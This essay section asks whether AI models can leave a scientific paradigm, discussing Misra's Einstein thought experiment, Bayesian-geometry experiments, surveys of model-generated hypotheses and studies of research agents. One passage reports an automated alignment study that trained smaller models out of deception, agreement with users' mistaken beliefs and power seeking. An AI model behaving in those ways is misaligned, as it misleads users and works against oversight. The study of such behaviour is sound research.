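Step 2 remains open. Riemann had stated the problem exactly and Lean could check a proof, whereas a new framework may change which questions people ask. Before the Riemann proof, the online writer Thane Ruthenis argued that AI mathematics had combined known pieces in predictable ways and produced nothing like "move 37", a move by AlphaGo in 2016 that surprised expert players. The chain of theta lifts may be such a move. Simplifying the proof should help mathematicians decide. Recombination will look like the better description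 if the proof reduces to a short argument from familiar tools. But if mathematicians need a new concept to explain why the chain works, and can then use it on unrelated problems, the proof will have contributed that concept as well as a theorem.

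## Whether new results amount to leaving a paradigm

Step 2 of the four-step argument is that interpolation cannot reach a new paradigm. Models that search and learn from rewards have solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades, but people had already stated those problems in the existing terms of their fields. In *Language models*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra (2025) argues that current models cannot go beyond such terms. Like Zahavy, who uses general relativity, he takes his example from Einstein. He imagines a model that has learned all the physics written before 1915 and has unlimited computing power. It could refine Newton's theory and connect existing results, he writes, but it would never reject absolute time and propose spacetime. That would require "creating a new conceptual structure, not navigating within an existing one".

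The date is too late for this example. Einstein gave up absolute time in 1905 and Hermann Minkowski proposed spacetime in 1908, so the imagined model's training text would cover both. The thought experiment works better if that text stops in 1904.

Misra (2026), in *Shannon Got AI This Far. Kolmogorov Shows Where It Stops*, describes what such a model would have known. Physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared light travelling back and forth along two perpendicular arms. If the Earth moves through the aether at speed v, and c is the speed of light, the trip along the direction of motion should take longer by a factor of

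1 / √(1 − v²/c²).

The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so Michelson and Morley expected light's travel times in two perpendicular directions to differ by about five parts in a billion. They found no difference. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald then proposed that objects shrink in the direction of motion by exactly the amount needed to cancel it, which would shorten the Earth's diameter by about six centimetres. This made the aether theory fit the measurement, so a learner that only fits measurements would have had no reason to look further.

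### What Misra means by a manifold

On a podcast in October 2025, Misra said that language models move through a known "Bayesian manifold" and that artificial general intelligence would create new ones. Notes on the episode, *Columbia CS Professor* (2025), quote him as saying that "these models navigate, they do not create". Chollet's theory uses "manifold" to mean the surface on which the data lie, whereas the research behind Misra's remark uses it to mean a curve among the vectors inside a network.

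Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained small transformers on a guessing game. Each round secretly gives every number from 1 to 20 its own partner from the same 20 numbers. The network sees the pairs one at a time and predicts the partner of the next number. After five pairs, 15 partners remain, so the ideal prediction gives each a probability of 1/15, an uncertainty of about 3.9 bits. After 18 pairs, two remain and the uncertainty is one bit. There are about 2.4 quintillion possible pairings and the networks trained on 100,000, so they could not have memorized the answers. The uncertainty of their predictions matched the ideal to within about a thousandth of a bit.

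Some of the vectors inside these networks lay along a curve, in order of how uncertain the prediction should be. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar ordering in full-sized language models. A vector's position on this curve reflects how sure the model is, whatever the subject. No point on the curve represents absolute time or any other concept, so the measurements cannot show whether a model could form a new concept. When Misra talks about creating manifolds, he means something closer to conceptual frameworks.

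### A theorem, an experiment and an analogy

Agarwal and colleagues also prove a theorem about the training penalty. With unlimited data and a network of unlimited capacity, the penalty is lowest when the network predicts as an ideal Bayesian would. For a question x, an answer y and examples c, the best prediction is

P(y | x, c) = Σ P(y | x, θ) P(θ | c),

where the sum runs over every possible rule θ, and each rule counts in proportion to its probability after the examples.

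The theorem suggests a precise version of Misra's claim. Updating on evidence multiplies a rule's probability by some number, so a rule that starts at zero stays at zero. Suppose that in the guessing game 3 goes with 7, and then 5 goes with 7 as well. The source of the training data never gives two numbers the same partner, so the ideal predictor gave this zero probability, and the evidence now contradicts every rule to which it gave a nonzero probability. A person might conclude that numbers can share a partner. Researchers could show a trained network pairs that break the rule in this way and test whether its later predictions recover.

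To apply this to physics, we would have to assume that the source of physics text before 1905 gave relativity a probability of zero. But Ernst Mach had already rejected absolute time in 1883, and a source that produced his doubts could plausibly have produced a paper that built on them. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to tracking a hidden state and eliminating possibilities, and say they have not shown Bayesian choice among models in general. The theorem describes an ideal predictor and the experiments concern small networks in games with known answers, so the claim about relativity is an analogy and needs its own evidence.

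In his 2026 essay, Misra gives another reason. The digits of π look random, but a short program generates them all:

π = 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …).

Shannon entropy measures how surprising the digits of π are, while Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces them. Misra argues that deep learning minimizes a measure derived from Shannon's and therefore learns the outputs but not the program. But the training loss also rewards learning the program, as it does with addition, because a network that could calculate π would predict its digits with almost no error, though training may not find that calculation.

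The two measures are also closer than the example suggests. According to the notes *Algorithmic Information Theory*, the expected length of the shortest program for a source's output equals the source's Shannon entropy, up to a constant. No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so failing to find it is not a weakness specific to neural networks. For the same reason, nobody can calculate Chollet's intelligence score exactly. A short program can also be slow to run. The error in the series for π after n terms is about 1/n, so ten correct decimal places take around ten billion terms.

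### What a model can state and what it can find

A model that can write and run programs has access to a universal computer, one that can simulate any other computer from a description of it. *algo info theory* explains that switching from one universal machine to another changes the length of the shortest program for a given output by at most a constant. The model's programs can therefore express any theory whose predictions a computer can calculate, including general relativity, which physicists use to simulate colliding black holes. The model gives every token some probability, so it could in principle write any such program.

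Misra's "never" is therefore too strong, particularly for a model with unlimited computing power. A better claim is that a model would not find the theory with a feasible amount of computing power.

As in the example of the ten-step solution, better judgement at each step can turn a hopeless search into an easy one, but nobody knows how likely a model is to produce a theory that doesn't exist yet. Someone must also recognize the theory among the failed attempts. If it appeared once in a million attempts and a physicist needed an hour to assess each, the search would take about 500 working years. A program that took a second for each would finish in 12 days, but one that compared predictions with the measurements available in 1905 would have scored Lorentz's theory as highly as Einstein's.

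Under this reading, step 2 is an estimate of two kinds of effort, which can change with each new model, rather than a permanent limit that follows from how models work. Critics could still be right in practice, because a theory that would take more than a century to find is out of reach for most purposes. The relevant evidence is how well models propose and choose ideas when no program can check which are right.

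### What scientists made of model hypotheses

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected such evidence from working scientists, using 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each preprint, a model extracted the puzzle that the authors had tried to solve, without their answer, and language models then proposed hypotheses about it. The study used 26 models. Each paper's authors rated five of the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

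Models without extended reasoning tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same puzzle. Reasoning models proposed a wider range, and Bao and colleagues found no reliable difference in variety between these models' hypotheses and those of the human authors. This weakens an older criticism from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), which found that a model's ideas lacked diversity, although reviewers judged them more novel than experts' ideas.

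*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that do research, explains how both can be true. For example, a thousand proposals could each blame a different disease on a different gut bacterium. Each may be new to the literature, but together they amount to one idea. The survey also reports that, in a later experiment, ideas that had scored highly for novelty did not hold up when researchers carried them out. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), however, finds that model ideas cluster around certain research patterns and paradigms, while ideas in human papers are more diverse. This doesn't contradict Bao and colleagues, because it concerns more than variety within a single puzzle.

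Every model, including an agent that could search the web, proposed null hypotheses far less often than people did. A null hypothesis is that an expected effect is absent, for example that a drug does not affect sleep. Bao and colleagues blame the training text, because journals seldom publish absent effects and laboratories rarely write down what failed. This matters for Misra's example, Einstein's paper, which made the aether unnecessary, because a habit of proposing that things exist makes such a step less likely. But a user can ask a model for null hypotheses, so the low rate may be easy to correct.

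The ratings are a poor guide to new paradigms. Scientists were most willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue any model's hypothesis, whatever they thought of its quality. Bao and colleagues then trained a model with 14 billion weights on the ratings. It predicted scientists' preferences up to 27% better than leading models, and matched those preferences more closely than conference reviewers agree with one another. So a model can learn part of scientific taste from examples, but it learns current taste, including scientists' preference for familiar ideas.

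Bao and colleagues conclude that systems drawing only on published literature are "condemned to recombination", and that AI must gather new data to go further. Their survey didn't test this. The puzzles came from papers written by humans, so even the best hypothesis answered a question that somebody had already asked.

### Agents with a whole research project

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents entire projects in AI research, the field whose next paradigm is at issue. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a model for tables of data is facing data unlike its training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional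 computing for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines. But the authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the authors' own first ideas, which suggests that the problems arose later, when the agents tested and developed them.

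The agent studying personas planned at least 36 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent tried six statistics of its own design, found no useful signal and concluded that none existed, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". Both agents consulted automated reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims.

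A new approach rarely looks good in its first small test. Suppose a method raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. A standard statistical test will detect the improvement only about 8% of the time if an agent tries the old and new methods on 50 examples each, but about 94% of the time with 2,000 each. An agent that relies on the smaller test will therefore usually drop the better method. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

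Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, but both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. The questions also came from the current paradigm. The results are evidence that AI had weak research judgement in mid-2026, but only indirect evidence about new paradigms.

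### Agents with a score to improve

Agents did much better when they had a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its collaborators, teams of five Claude agents searched for ways to train smaller models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Several benchmarks measured each kind, and the score was the geometric mean of the share of the possible improvement achieved on each benchmark. A method that achieved 40% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero.

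Twenty-eight experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven of the ten behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 were equally good and the scores had random errors of two points, the best would look about five points better than it really was. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

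The agents mostly stayed close to published methods. Of their proposals for reducing agreement with users' mistaken beliefs, 98% used the same basic method, and 95% of those for reducing power seeking shared a different one. When a model rejected proposals that weren't novel enough, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 in one case and from 42 to 66 in the other, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. In conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the more novel method was much better at reducing power seeking but worse at reducing agreement with users. Agents can produce less typical ideas on request, but those ideas don't always work better.

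This success may not extend to research without a score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves fuzzy tasks, in which people and agents can share blind spots and become confident in a wrong answer. Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that training a model on protein-folding questions improved its spatial, graph and scientific reasoning. These gains suggest that skills transfer between tasks with clear right answers, but transfer to tasks without them is harder.

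### What would count as a new paradigm

We could conclude that a model had left a paradigm only if its work contained a new concept that no human had supplied, that could not be expressed in the earlier framework, and that other researchers adopted.

Adoption matters because a model can invent any number of new terms. The best sign would be that researchers unconnected to the developer use the concept on problems other than the one it came from. The concept of energy, for instance, began in mechanics and is now used in every branch of physics.

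The requirement that the earlier framework could not state the concept has to refer to the framework's assumptions rather than its language, because a universal computer can run any computable theory. In relativity, two events 300 kilometres apart that are simultaneous for someone on the ground are a ten-millionth of a second apart for someone travelling from one location towards the other at 30 kilometres per second. Anyone can write that sentence in Newton's language, but it contradicts his assumption that everyone shares the same time. AlphaGo's move 37 would fail this requirement, even though it surprised experts and no human supplied it, because the rules of Go had always allowed the move.

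The source of the concept may be hardest to establish. A person can supply it through the prompt, the training text or the choice of what to check. People may also create it afterwards. The mathematician David Bessis writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* that the hard work in mathematics is often making sense of existing results. If mathematicians work through Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis and extract a concept that Claude never formulated, they will deserve part of the credit. A model that proposed a new area of study itself would be a clearer case of leaving a paradigm. The mathematician Emily Riehl said in Science Friday's *Could AI make mathematicians obsolete* that there were no examples of AI proposing "new mathematical universes to explore".

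### Why the judgement takes years

In 1905, Einstein also proposed that light comes in separate units. When leading physicists recommended him to the Prussian Academy of Sciences in 1913, they excused this idea as one where he had gone too far. Most physicists accepted it only after Arthur Compton's X-ray experiments in the 1920s, so a panel that judged it after five years would have rejected it.

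Judges' standards also change. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), the same scientists rated the same idea on two occasions, to separate changes in their standards from differences between ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures whether models propose research that the field pursued in 2026, but a proposal that nobody pursued could be either poor or ahead of its time. The benchmark therefore also has eleven reviewers assess proposals and real papers without knowing which are which, though reviewers can apply only the standards they have now.

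Hindsight can make a new idea look like a recombination. Lorentz had published the main equations of special relativity by 1904, and Poincaré had questioned whether distant events have a single correct order. Someone who knows Einstein's theory can pick these ingredients out of thousands of papers and conclude that he only had to combine them. Without the theory, they would also have had to work out which ingredients mattered. If Einstein's work is a recombination because its ingredients already existed, step 2 is false even for its most famous supporting example. If it isn't, critics can't dismiss a model's idea merely by finding its ingredients afterwards.

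Hindsight can also make a model look more perceptive than it was. If a company keeps a million of its model's proposals and one turns out right ten years later, publishing that one shows only that the model made many guesses. To prevent this, the company could publish a short, dated list of the model's best ideas, with the prompts, before anyone knows which will succeed.

Researchers could avoid some of the wait by carrying out Misra's thought experiment with a model trained only on text from before 1905. They would ask the model for explanations of the Michelson–Morley result and have it rank them before anyone read them. If relativity were in the top ten, that would be strong evidence against step 2. If a physicist found it at position 6,318, the model would have produced the idea without identifying it as a good one. The prompt would also need care, because asking what follows if light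 has the same speed for every observer gives the model one of Einstein's two postulates.
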